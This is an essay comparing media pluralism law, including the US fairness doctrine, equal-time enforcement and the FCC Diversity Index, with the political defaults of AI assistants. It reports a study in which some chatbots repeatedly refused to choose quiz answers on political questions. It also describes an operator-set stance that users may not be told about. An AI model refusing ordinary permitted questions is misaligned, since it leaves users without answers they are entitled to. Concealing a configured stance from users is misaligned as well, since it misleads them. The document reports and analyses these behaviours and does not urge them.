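# Media pluralism law and the political and moral defaults of AI assistants

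## Why compare the default stances of AI assistants with media ownership?

Media pluralism law is the set of rules democracies use to try to prevent a few people or organizations from holding too much influence over public opinion. It developed around newspapers and broadcasting. Some of its rules limit how much of the press or broadcasting one owner may hold, and others require broadcasters to present more than one side of a dispute. AI assistants, meaning general-purpose AI systems that answer users in conversation, whether in an app, a search engine or a device, have started to do part of what newspapers did. People ask them what the government decided yesterday and whether it was a good idea. A few companies make the assistants that most people use, and each assistant has to respond somehow to political questions from users who have given no hint of their own politics.

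An AI assistant's default stance is the position, framing, weighting or refusal it shows on a contested question when the user has not asked for a particular viewpoint. If a user types only "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", the assistant can show its default stance in several ways. It could answer yes or no. It could withhold a verdict but still favour one side, for example by treating the question as one of fairness rather than growth, or by giving one side three paragraphs and the other a line. It could send the user to four articles from newspapers with the same political leaning. It could also decline to discuss the subject, or set out the arguments on each side without giving a verdict.

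The even-handed survey belongs on that list as much as the blunt yes does. The tax question comes from the *Model Spec* (2025), a public document in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave and gives an answer it approves of. That answer starts with revenue for public services and rich people's greater ability to pay, then lists the counterarguments of less investment, slower growth and capital leaving for tax havens. The answer is fair, but it leaves out the libertarian argument that the state has no claim on the money whatever the economic effects, and the egalitarian argument for taxing fortunes because they buy political power. Somebody chose which arguments to include and in what order, and a user who reads only this answer may never learn that there were others.

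All these forms occur in practice. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, put two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025. The researchers asked each question in a fresh window, ran it three times and, when a chatbot would not choose, told it up to five times to pick one of the options. Most chose an option after a reminder or two. Google's Gemini kept refusing. Claude Sonnet 4, from the company Anthropic, picked options but always added context about the state of the debate. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often, or picked an option and called the choice arbitrary. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave the conservative answer almost every time. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited a handful of conservative outlets whatever the question, yet its answers scored left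 of centre on both quizzes, so an answer and its sources can lean in opposite directions. Few people give an assistant a multiple-choice quiz, and these models are a year old, so the results are better evidence that the forms exist than of how often users meet each one.

### How a company sets a default

Companies set some parts of a default on purpose and inherit others, mostly from training data. A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, and it picks up the leanings of the people who wrote it. Brookings attributes the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots partly to Reddit and Wikipedia, which it says supply a plurality of the training material. Outsiders can't really check this. In *Who Owns the Answer*, a study of media pluralism and automated answers, Dragomir (2026) includes full training datasets among the things regulators can barely observe.

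The company then adjusts the model in post-training by rewarding some answers over others. Human raters often supply the preferences by scoring outputs, so it matters who the raters are and what instructions they follow. A company can also write the preferences down. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

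Post-training can change a default quickly. In July 2025 a user of the social network X asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day he released a version that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Brookings thinks fine-tuning, a form of post-training, most likely explains Grok's shift to the right. But the control was crude, since Grok moved right on one of the two quizzes and still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

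System prompts and web search also shape an assistant's answers after training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic has put its rules on political even-handedness in the Claude app's system prompt, and reports that such prompts can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. When an assistant searches the web before answering, the retrieval system determines which pages the answer can draw on. Dragomir describes such processes as editorial in effect, regardless of what the people who run them call themselves.

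### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe for political questions

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and each trains its models to follow it. Anthropic calls its document a "constitution" and describes it as a crucial part of the training process. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as "overridable starting points", the model's best guess at what to do when nobody has stated a preference.

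Under the political rules in the Model Spec, the assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give the legal, social and cultural context and generally take no stance. Fundamental rights are an exception. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the assistant should plainly call it wrong. Where a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants the strongest argument for each position, with attention allocated "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support are different measures, and OpenAI does not specify which population's acceptance counts. A view held by a tenth of Americans and most Indians could therefore get a line or a page.

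OpenAI also treats silence as a stance. Its assistant must not steer users through selective emphasis, omission or refusal to engage, and it should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive, since a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe small edits and changes concerning teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of what models can do, but no changes about political topics.

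Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) states that Claude should be fair, and be seen as fair, by people across the political spectrum. Claude should err towards balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Like a professional who deals with the public, it should not volunteer political opinions.

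Both companies let businesses and developers who build on their models change the default. Anthropic allows these businesses, which it calls operators, to switch off balanced perspectives, for instance in an app for debate practice. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user then asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, it simply answers no, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, however, OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

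The documents are good evidence of what the two companies want, but weaker evidence of how their models will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong lesson. It also can't cover every situation, and what a model learns may carry over to new situations in ways nobody intended.

An exercise in Claude's constitution is relevant to the comparison with the media. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine the same message arriving from a thousand different users, and says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic uses the exercise to judge risky requests, such as a question about dangerous mixtures of household chemicals. It applies equally to the question of taxing the rich, because an assistant's default stance reaches everyone who asks,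 not just the few people a dinner guest could influence.

### The worry behind ownership rules

A newspaper, too, puts one editorial line in front of many people, and democracies have made laws about it. Dragomir traces the reasoning to the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker, who argued in 2006 that democracy requires media ownership to be widely spread. Whoever can shape public opinion holds a kind of political power, and a self-governing people has reason to worry when a few hold most of it. This concern applies even to a proprietor who has never pressured an editor, because the proprietor still could. European media law calls the capacity to influence how the public forms its opinions "opinion power", and its rules on media concentration aim to keep that power dispersed.

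Lawmakers have had two main ways of protecting media diversity. External pluralism relies on many independent outlets, each free to take its own line, and ownership caps support it. Internal pluralism requires a single outlet to present differing views. According to *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), a background study for the Council of Europe, internal pluralism came first in Europe, inside public service broadcasting, and external pluralism followed once governments had opened the market to private companies. This order makes sense because where there is only one broadcaster, any balance has to come from within it.

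Seen this way, the two behaviour documents are promises of internal pluralism, except that the companies made them voluntarily and can rewrite them. Gab has added something closer to external pluralism by offering an assistant with its own viewpoint to people who distrust the mainstream ones.

It also matters which kind of diversity is meant. In 1999 the communications scholar Philip Napoli distinguished the three kinds that are usually discussed. Source diversity is about how many independent owners and producers supply the public with information. Content diversity is about how much that information differs in subject and viewpoint. Exposure diversity is about what people actually take in. A country with thirty newspapers that all print the same news agency copy has many sources but little content diversity. Even if the newspapers disagreed about everything, exposure diversity would be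 low if each citizen read only one.

Of the aspects of media pluralism, AI assistants most threaten exposure to different sources, because a user may read only the assistant's answer, even if it draws on twenty sources. Dragomir cites a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI-generated summary appeared, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits where one appeared. Searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

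Brogi and Albanesi describe generative AI systems as gatekeepers that increasingly determine which information surfaces and even how a story is framed. They also fear an "audience of one", in which each person receives a personalised stream of information and no shared public debate is left. The two fears conflict, because an assistant that adapted to each user's politics would avoid exposing the whole public to the same political lean but would also remove some of the public's common ground.

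### Counting firms and counting viewpoints

Competition authorities usually express concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares written as fractions, a monopoly scores 1 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Authorities often use percentages instead, which puts a monopoly at 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. For three firms with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. One divided by the index gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Here it is about 2.6. If the two largest firms merge, the shares become 80% and 20%, the index rises to 0.68, and the effective number drops to about 1.5.

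Revenue shares are probably the wrong shares to square when measuring opinion power. Attention share, the fraction of people's time or queries on public affairs that goes to one source, is closer to what the law is concerned with. With either measure, the index's main limitation is that it counts firms and does not account for the content of their products. If the firms with 50% and 30% stay separate but their assistants give practically the same answers to contested questions, the HHI stays at 0.38. Grouping the assistants by stance instead of by owner gives 0.68, the same figure a merger would produce.

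Viewpoint concentration is the degree to which a public gets its answers to contested questions from a few sources with similar stances. It can be high even when ownership looks fairly dispersed, and it may also be low when ownership is concentrated. A dominant assistant that set out every reasonable view would be less worrying than its share of attention suggests. Rules on internal pluralism were meant to achieve roughly this with a monopoly broadcaster.

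Legislators wrote media ownership rules for proprietors who could hire and fire editors. Should democracies govern the political and moral defaults of a few AI assistants the same way?

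## How did the US fairness doctrine work, and did it widen debate?

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US radio and television stations, required every station to give opposing views a hearing. This policy, the fairness doctrine, imposed internal pluralism by law on private, for-profit companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now promise something similar voluntarily. People still disagree about whether the doctrine put more views on the air or frightened stations into avoiding controversial issues.

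The FCC started out much stricter. In 1941 a company called Mayflower tried to take over the frequency of a Boston station that had broadcast political editorials. Mayflower failed, but the FCC used the case to declare that a broadcaster could not be an advocate, and for eight years stations could not broadcast their own opinions. Scholars have long considered this a clear violation of the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech and a free press, although according to the encyclopedia entry *Fairness Doctrine (Historical Development And Update)* nobody ever challenged it in court. In 1946 the FCC suggested, in a report nicknamed the Blue Book, that stations had a duty to cover controversial subjects. The broadcasters' trade association lobbied for the right to editorialise, and in 1949 the FCC granted it on the condition that stations also let their audiences hear from the other sides.

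### A duty to cover and a duty to balance

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011), a station had to spend a reasonable part of its airtime on controversial issues of public importance, and when it did so, it had to make room for contrasting views held by "responsible elements". The station had to identify the opposing views and the people best able to present them, even if nobody asked for airtime. If no sponsor would pay for the reply, the station bore the cost. No particular person had a right to appear, though, and the reply could come weeks later in a different programme, since the FCC looked at a station's output as a whole.

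The FCC left a lot to the station's judgement. It asked whether the licensee had acted reasonably and in good faith, forgave honest mistakes, and did not assess the merits of the views. But it counted a wide range of subjects as controversial issues, including pay television, programmes describing socialist governments and a nutritionist's advice about diet. Someone also had to decide which elements of the community counted as responsible.

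In 1967 the FCC added two narrower rules that left less to judgement. If a station broadcast a personal attack on someone involved in a public issue, it had a week to notify that person, send them a script or tape and offer them a chance to reply on air. If it endorsed a candidate in an editorial, it had to let the other candidates or their representatives respond. From 1971 stations also had to report what they had done to address issues that concerned their communities, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *fairness doctrine*.

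The FCC relied on complaints rather than routinely monitoring programmes. A listener had to name the station, the issue and the broadcast, explain why the issue was controversial and important, and give grounds for believing that the station had also neglected the other side in the rest of its schedule, which could take weeks of listening. If the complaint met these requirements, the FCC asked the station to respond and then ruled. It usually imposed at most an order to provide time, but it could also count a violation against the station when its licence came up for renewal, or refuse the renewal.

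In its 1974 review of the doctrine, the FCC reported that it had received about 2,400 fairness complaints in the 1973 fiscal year and had passed 94 of them, roughly 4%, to stations for comment. It ruled against stations only a handful of times a year. These figures don't count what stations did before a complaint reached the FCC, so the doctrine may have been a heavier burden than they suggest. A station manager who received an angry letter could give away half an hour of airtime, hire a lawyer or drop the programme, and none of those choices would be recorded as a ruling.

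### Red Lion, Tornillo and the scarcity of frequencies

One complaint that reached the Supreme Court began in November 1964, when WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a fifteen-minute talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred J. Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. He said Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges against city officials, had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication, and had defended Alger Hiss, a former official accused of spying for the Soviet Union. Cook demanded time to reply, and the station refused. He complained to the FCC, which ruled that the station had failed to meet its obligations. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling.

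The station appealed again. By then another appeals court had struck down the personal-attack and political-editorial rules, so the Supreme Court took the two disputes together and in 1969 sided with the FCC in both. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the Court reasoned that two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so someone has to allocate frequencies, and there are too few for everyone who wants one. Because everyone without a licence must stay off the air so that the licensee can be heard, the licensee holds the frequency partly on behalf of the public, and the government may require the licensee to share it. The justices held that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of the broadcaster. US broadcasting law still depends on this argument from the shortage of frequencies, known as the scarcity rationale.

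The broadcasters had warned that stations would avoid controversy to escape the cost of airing replies. The U.S. Supreme Court called this danger "at best, speculative" and added that the FCC could insist on coverage. But the Court said it could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced the amount and quality of coverage.

The scarcity rationale had critics before the Court adopted it. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that nearly everything is scarce, including newsprint, and that stations interfered with each other because nobody owned the frequencies. He argued that if the government sold frequencies like land, it would have no more reason to supervise a station's opinions than a newspaper's. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has still kept reaffirming the rationale, because some people who want a station can't have one, however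 many stations there are. It adds that mergers may make the justices less ready to accept that the number of channels has solved the problem.

Five years after *Red Lion*, the Court had to decide whether newspapers could owe the same duty. A Florida law of 1913 gave any candidate whom a newspaper had attacked the right to a free printed reply. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it against the *Miami Herald* in 1972. His lawyers argued that the few people who controlled the press could shape opinion unanswered, because most cities had only one daily newspaper, chains owned many of them, and hardly anyone could afford to start a rival. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out this argument at length in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), but the Court ruled unanimously for the newspaper.

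Burger reasoned that an order to print something is as much a command as an order not to, and that printing a reply uses space and money the editor would have spent on something else. Editors who face that penalty may decide it is safest to avoid controversy. He added that the law would be unconstitutional even if a reply cost nothing, because the government may not take over the editor's job of choosing what goes into a newspaper.

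Burger oddly never mentioned Red Lion, even though the Court was now relying on a danger it had dismissed as speculative five years earlier, with little new evidence. Newspapers were also less plentiful than stations, with about 1,750 dailies in 1974 and several times as many broadcasters. The cases differed because broadcasters used frequencies licensed by the government, while newspapers needed no licence. Anyone applying these cases to AI assistants has to address the fact that Tornillo's lawyers described private control over opinion in terms close to today's, and lost.

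### How politicians used the complaint process

Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, looked into Cook's complaint for his book *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). He found that the Democratic National Committee had assisted Cook's work against right-wing broadcasters, bought his Goldwater book in bulk, and organised more than a thousand letters demanding airtime from stations that carried right-wing programmes. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under President Kennedy, said that the plan was to "use the Fairness Doctrine to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. *Back to Muzak?* (Gattuso, 2007), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, opens with the remark, and opponents of the doctrine often quote it. Ruder was recalling events from a decade earlier and may have exaggerated what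 the letters achieved, but his remark is hard to dismiss because he was admitting to the plan rather than accusing others of it.

In *The Radio Right* (2020), the historian Paul Matzko traces the campaign to the White House. In 1963 the Kennedy administration quietly backed a committee in favour of the nuclear test ban treaty, which demanded free time to answer conservative programmes that attacked the treaty. That September the FCC ruled that stations could not turn down a reply just because nobody would pay for it. This was serious for small stations, because preachers like Hargis bought their airtime and their fees were a large part of some stations' income. Dropping a preacher became cheaper than keeping him once each attack he aired could bring a demand for free reply time.

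In 1965, a seminary led by Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist minister with a large national radio audience, took control of WXUR, a station in Media, Pennsylvania. Local religious and civic groups had opposed the sale, and they kept complaining about the station's broadcasts. An FCC hearing examiner recommended renewing the licence, but the commissioners overruled him in 1970 and denied the renewal. The station went off the air in 1973.

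The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision against WXUR in 1972, but the judges disagreed on the reason. Edward Tamm relied on both the fairness violations and the seminary's misleading statements about the programmes it planned. J. Skelly Wright relied on the misleading statements alone. David Bazelon, the chief judge, dissented because he thought a dispute over how to give the public more voices had deprived it of one. Critics usually present WXUR as the station that the fairness doctrine shut down, but it might have kept its licence if lack of balance had been the only problem. That possibility would hardly have reassured small broadcasters in 1973.

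Republicans also used licences as leverage. Gattuso quotes President Nixon's remark in 1972 that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" over its Watergate coverage, which he made before pointing out that the company had television licences to renew. That threat didn't involve the fairness doctrine. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, John Samples and Matzko describe the Federal Radio Commission's battle with the preacher Bob Shuler in the early 1930s and the Roosevelt administration's attempt to keep newspapers that opposed the New Deal out of radio. Both episodes came before the doctrine began in 1949. Officials already had leverage over stations because they issued the licences, and the doctrine added a respectable procedure that outsiders could start with a letter.

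### Repeal

In 1984 the Supreme Court hinted in a footnote that it might reconsider the scarcity rationale for regulating broadcasters if Congress or the FCC signalled that technology had made it outdated. President Reagan's FCC, which disliked the doctrine, responded with its 1985 Fairness Report. The report concluded that the doctrine substantially chilled speech, meaning that stations avoided lawful speech for fear of the consequences.

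Listeners complained far more often that a station had left out their side of an issue than that it had ignored the issue altogether. The FCC therefore enforced the duty to present opposing views but almost never the duty to cover controversial issues. In one of the rare exceptions, in 1976, it ruled against a radio station in West Virginia coal country that had ignored strip mining. Stations ran almost no risk by avoiding controversy, but covering it could leave them with legal bills even if they defeated a complaint.

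The FCC cited accounts from broadcasters and would-be advertisers as evidence that the doctrine made stations hold back. A Southern California radio station had invested in a series on religious cults, then cancelled it after estimating the cost of a fairness challenge. The National Rifle Association and a trade group for glass packaging described stations that refused their advertisements on ballot measures. Dan Rather, the anchor of CBS News, recalled newsroom conversations about how regulators might react to a report. These accounts are believable, and they show that some stations did hold back. But they came from companies and groups with an interest in the outcome, and the FCC had no measure of what stations would have broadcast without the doctrine. No one could list the programmes that existed only because of the doctrine, either.

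The FCC left the doctrine in place in 1985 because it wasn't sure it had the power to repeal it. In 1959 Congress had added a sentence to the Communications Act about stations' obligation to allow discussion of conflicting views, and it was unclear whether that had made the doctrine part of the statute. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit held that it had not. Congress then passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, by 59 votes to 31 in the Senate and 302 to 102 in the House, but Reagan vetoed it in June 1987 and its supporters did not have the votes to override him.

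By then the FCC had a suitable case, which began in 1982 when WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements that presented a nuclear power plant as a sound investment for the state. The Syracuse Peace Council complained that the station had not broadcast the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. The station's owner argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and an appeals court ordered the FCC to address that argument. In August 1987 the FCC agreed with the owner. It accepted the lenient test from Red Lion, under which a restriction on broadcasters must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest, but found that the doctrine failed it because a rule that made stations say less could not serve the government's interest in lively public debate.

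The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 1989 without deciding the constitutional question. It deferred to the FCC's alternative finding that the doctrine did not serve the public interest (Magarian 2012). The personal-attack and political-editorial rules formally remained in effect until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to abolish them because the agency had never ruled on requests to reconsider them. In 2011 House Republicans asked the FCC to delete the remaining references to the doctrine, and it did so that August. The Supreme Court has never overruled Red Lion, so it is unclear whether a new fairness doctrine for broadcasters would survive in court.

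### What happened on the radio after 1987

Repeal let economists compare radio before and after the doctrine. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, reasoned that the doctrine discouraged controversial speech because a station that broadcast it might have to give the other side free airtime. If they were right, such speech should have increased after repeal. They counted US radio stations by format from 1975 to 1995 and found that news, talk and public affairs formats rose from about 7% of AM stations in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. A related paper for the libertarian Cato Institute also draws on evidence from 1981, when the FCC loosened other controls on radio content.

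The increase is real and large, but it is harder to say whether repeal caused it, because other things changed for AM stations in the same years. Music sounds better on FM, which overtook AM in total listening at the end of the 1970s. AM stations needed programming that sounded fine on a worse signal, and talk was the obvious choice. Satellites also made it cheap to send one programme to hundreds of stations. Rush Limbaugh, who became the most popular conservative host in the country, was already doing a political show in Sacramento in 1984, while the doctrine was in force. When he went national in 1988, many stations got his show in return for advertising time instead of a fee.

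The shift of music listeners to FM is unlikely to explain the rise of talk radio on its own, because most of them had left AM well before talk formats took off. Satellites remain a possible explanation, since they spread at about the same time as repeal. Because repeal applied to every station at once, Hazlett and Sosa had no group of stations still under the doctrine to compare with. Repeal probably did affect the kind of talk radio that developed, since a station broadcasting three hours of Limbaugh a day under the old rules would probably have faced legal complaints. Conservative hosts seem to have thought repeal mattered too. When the idea of reviving the doctrine resurfaced in the 2000s, the Pew Research Center reported that some of them were warning listeners about a "Hush Rush Bill".

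Formats are also a poor measure of how widely debate ranges. A station that switches from country music to Limbaugh adds political speech to the air but doesn't necessarily expose any listener to a second opinion, and conservatives came to dominate the new talk stations. The historian Brian Rosenwald, whose view Matzko relays on the economics website Econlib, thinks this was partly because liberal hosts had to compete for listeners with the publicly subsidised stations of National Public Radio, while conservative hosts faced less competition. Hazlett and Sosa's figures are good evidence that stations aired more talk after 1987, but they don't show whether the public heard a wider range of views.

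Some evidence supports the doctrine's defenders. In *After the Fairness Doctrine* (1990), the communications scholar Patricia Aufderheide looked for the promised increase in controversial programmes after repeal and found little sign of it. She argued that commercial caution had kept stations away from controversy more than regulation had, and that repeal took away a tool local groups had used to be heard. However, she was writing within three years of repeal, before most of the growth in talk radio.

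Two older cases support the doctrine better. In early 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf pressed the FCC to make a New York television station air replies to its cigarette advertisements. The FCC ruled that year that stations carrying such advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations broadcast anti-smoking messages, largely free of charge, until a ban on cigarette advertising took effect in January 1971. Cigarette consumption per adult fell in each year from 1968 to 1970, then rose for three years after the advertisements and most of the replies had disappeared. Other things also influenced smoking in those years, but it's hard to find a clearer example of a rule that put on the air an argument commercial stations didn't want to carry.

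The other case comes from Jackson, Mississippi, where the television station WLBT had for years kept supporters of civil rights off the air. Black residents and the United Church of Christ challenged its licence, citing violations of the fairness doctrine among other evidence. In 1966 the D.C. Circuit ruled that viewers had a right to take part in licensing proceedings, and three years later it overturned the renewal of the station's licence. Critics who cite WXUR against the doctrine should also consider WLBT as evidence in its favour.

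The media historian Victor Pickard defends the fairness doctrine's ambition more than its results. *America's Battle for Media Democracy* (2014) describes how reformers in the 1940s tried and failed to loosen commercial control of broadcasting. The doctrine was what remained of their programme. It relied on owners to behave well and left them in place, whereas ownership limits are meant to make any one owner's behaviour matter less.

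### Equal time for candidates in 2025 and 2026

People often confuse the fairness doctrine with the equal-opportunities rule, or "equal time", which is older, still in force, and concerns candidates rather than issues. The equal-time rule dates from the Radio Act of 1927 (Debbie Dingell, *Rep. Dingell Letter to FCC on Equal Time Rule*, 2026). If a station lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime, it must offer the candidate's opponents comparable time and placement. In 1959 Congress exempted "bona fide" newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events.

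For decades the FCC interpreted the equal time rule's exemption for interviews broadly. In 2002 it decided that *The View*, a daytime talk show on ABC, qualified, and in 2006 it decided the same about interviews on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) describes how this changed under Brendan Carr, President Trump's choice as FCC chairman. In September 2025 Carr suggested that *The View* was breaking the rule by inviting Democratic candidates. That month he also threatened ABC with regulatory action over a joke by its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended Kimmel.

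In January 2026 the FCC (2026) said it had seen no evidence that any current daytime or late-night television talk show would qualify for the exemption. A programme qualifies only if it runs on a regular schedule, the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and its makers choose guests for their newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidate. The last condition requires officials to judge a producer's motives. Carr argues that broadcasters had stretched a single ruling about Leno to cover every similar show, and the FCC does treat such rulings as specific to one programme.

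The new guidance applies only to television. NewscastStudio's *FCC’s selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026) points out that the television shows that have drawn the FCC's attention tend to have liberal hosts and Democratic guests, while conservative hosts who regularly interview Republican candidates dominate talk radio. ABC has made the same objection.

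*The View* interviewed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, on 2 February, and the FCC opened an investigation. *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reported that the show then booked fewer candidates. ABC asked the FCC to confirm the 2002 decision. By July the public had sent in more than 77,000 comments, and ABC told the agency that an undeniable majority supported the show, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). In September, after another FCC warning, Kimmel put his own interview with Talarico on YouTube, where the rule doesn't apply. Stephen Colbert of CBS had earlier moved a candidate interview there too, according to *Jimmy Kimmel Bumps James Talarico Interview To YouTube* (Venable, 2026).

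Some complaints about double standards are unfounded. Days after the warning to ABC, the sports channel ESPN interviewed the Republican senator Ted Cruz, and a group of college Democrats asked why that was allowed. Carr replied that ESPN is a cable channel and that Cruz was not running for anything (Baertlein, 2026, *Republican senator's TV interview passes muster with FCC's Carr*). Carr was right on both points under the text of the law. Cruz had criticised the FCC's treatment of Disney, ABC's parent company, and said the agency should not act as "the speech police".

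A court has since ruled against the FCC, though over licences and not equal time. The FCC had called in the licences of ABC's own stations for early review, citing the company's diversity practices. On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review as retaliation for speech the administration disliked, in a preliminary ruling that relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Carr. She found that early renewal proceedings would "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), *The View* had stopped hosting candidates altogether in the months before the November elections. Carr remains defiant, according to Butts's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (2026).

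### Why enforcement by complaint rewards silence

Congress wrote the equal-time rule so that stations would treat candidates alike, and *The View* complied by inviting none of them. Broadcasters had described the same response to the FCC in 1985, but this time reporters could see the bookings fall. ABC had more to fear than an order to invite a Republican, because the FCC was also threatening its licences. The episode therefore can't show how stations behave under a neutral regulator. It does show that a hostile regulator can change programming without ruling against a show, since Carr did so with only a notice and an investigation.

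A duty of balance that depends on complaints works best for people organised enough to complain. Banzhaf and the United Church of Christ were, and they got arguments on the air that stations had excluded. The Democratic National Committee was also organised enough. The procedure worked the same way for a neglected public as for a political party pursuing its opponents, and a station could avoid either kind of complaint by dropping the subject.

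The Congressional Research Service doubts that any agency could have enforced the duty to cover as firmly as the duty to balance, which would have been the obvious remedy. The agency would have had to monitor every station all the time and know which issues mattered most in each community. In 1987 the FCC considered other designs, including ending case-by-case enforcement and opening a block of airtime to any member of the public, and rejected them all. Silence is easier to detect in an AI assistant, since a researcher can ask each one the same thousand political questions and count the refusals.

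## How have regulators put a number on power over opinion?

A limit on media ownership means officials don't have to judge programmes, but they still have to measure influence to decide how much is too much. Competition authorities can use revenue because they worry mainly about prices. Influence over opinion has no natural unit, so regulators in the United States, Germany, Britain and Italy each chose something they could count. Three of the four measures later failed in court.

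### The FCC's Diversity Index

In 2003 the FCC replaced two rules on joint ownership of newspapers, television stations and radio stations with a single set of limits. To find the local markets where mergers threatened the range of viewpoints, it invented the Diversity Index, which applied the HHI to several media at once. The FCC called the index "consumer-centric" because a survey of where people got their local news supplied the weights. Broadcast television received 33.8%, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, the internet 12.5% and weekly newspapers 8.6%. Within television, radio and daily newspapers, every outlet got an equal share. The formula was:

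Diversity Index = sum over owners of (sum over media of the medium's weight × the owner's share of outlets in that medium)²

New York had 23 television stations, so each counted for 4.3% of television. Television had a weight of 33.8%, which gave each station 1.5% of the whole market. One of those stations belonged to Dutchess Community College. The New York Times Company owned one of 21 daily newspapers, worth 1.0%, and one of 60 radio stations, worth 0.4%, for a total of 1.4%. By this measure, the college had slightly more power over opinion in New York than the Times company did. The FCC's own table for the city gave Gannett, the owner of six suburban dailies, 5.8%, about four times the Times company's share.

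A group of activists and much of the broadcasting industry challenged the limits from opposite sides. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, did not object to starting from the HHI. But it objected to the equal shares, and wrote that accepting the New York result would require it "to abandon both logic and reality".

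The FCC defended ignoring audience size by arguing that a station could change its format at any time, so its current audience was a poor guide to its future influence. It also feared that measuring the audience for news would force officials to decide which programmes were news, which might raise constitutional problems. The judges replied that the FCC had already avoided that problem when it set the weights, by asking people where they got their news, and that it could have asked the same about individual stations.

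The court also thought the FCC had given the internet too much weight. Most local news online came from the websites of newspapers and television stations, and repeated what those outlets had already reported. The FCC had excluded cable television because it lacked independent local news, and couldn't explain why it still counted the internet.

The effect of that choice was more mixed than either side suggested. The FCC treated each type of internet connection as a single owner, and all weekly newspapers together as another. This added 183 points to every market's score, almost half of New York's total of 373. If the FCC had dropped the internet and scaled up the other weights, the score of Charlottesville, Virginia, would have risen from 1,358 to about 1,630, while New York's would have fallen to about 344.

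Finally, the limits did not match the scores. In a market with five television stations, the FCC allowed one company to own a newspaper, a television station and half the permitted number of radio stations, a combination that would raise the index by 393 points on average. It banned a company from owning a newspaper and two television stations, which would have raised the index by only 376. The Third Circuit was willing to let the FCC choose the limits, but required it to set them consistently. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the FCC could fix the flaws at its next regular review.

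The FCC didn't repair the index. Its December 2007 order relied in part on a presumption about the country's 20 largest markets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules*. In 2017 the FCC abolished the restriction on owning a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same market, and the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the repeal in 2021.

### Television equivalents in Germany

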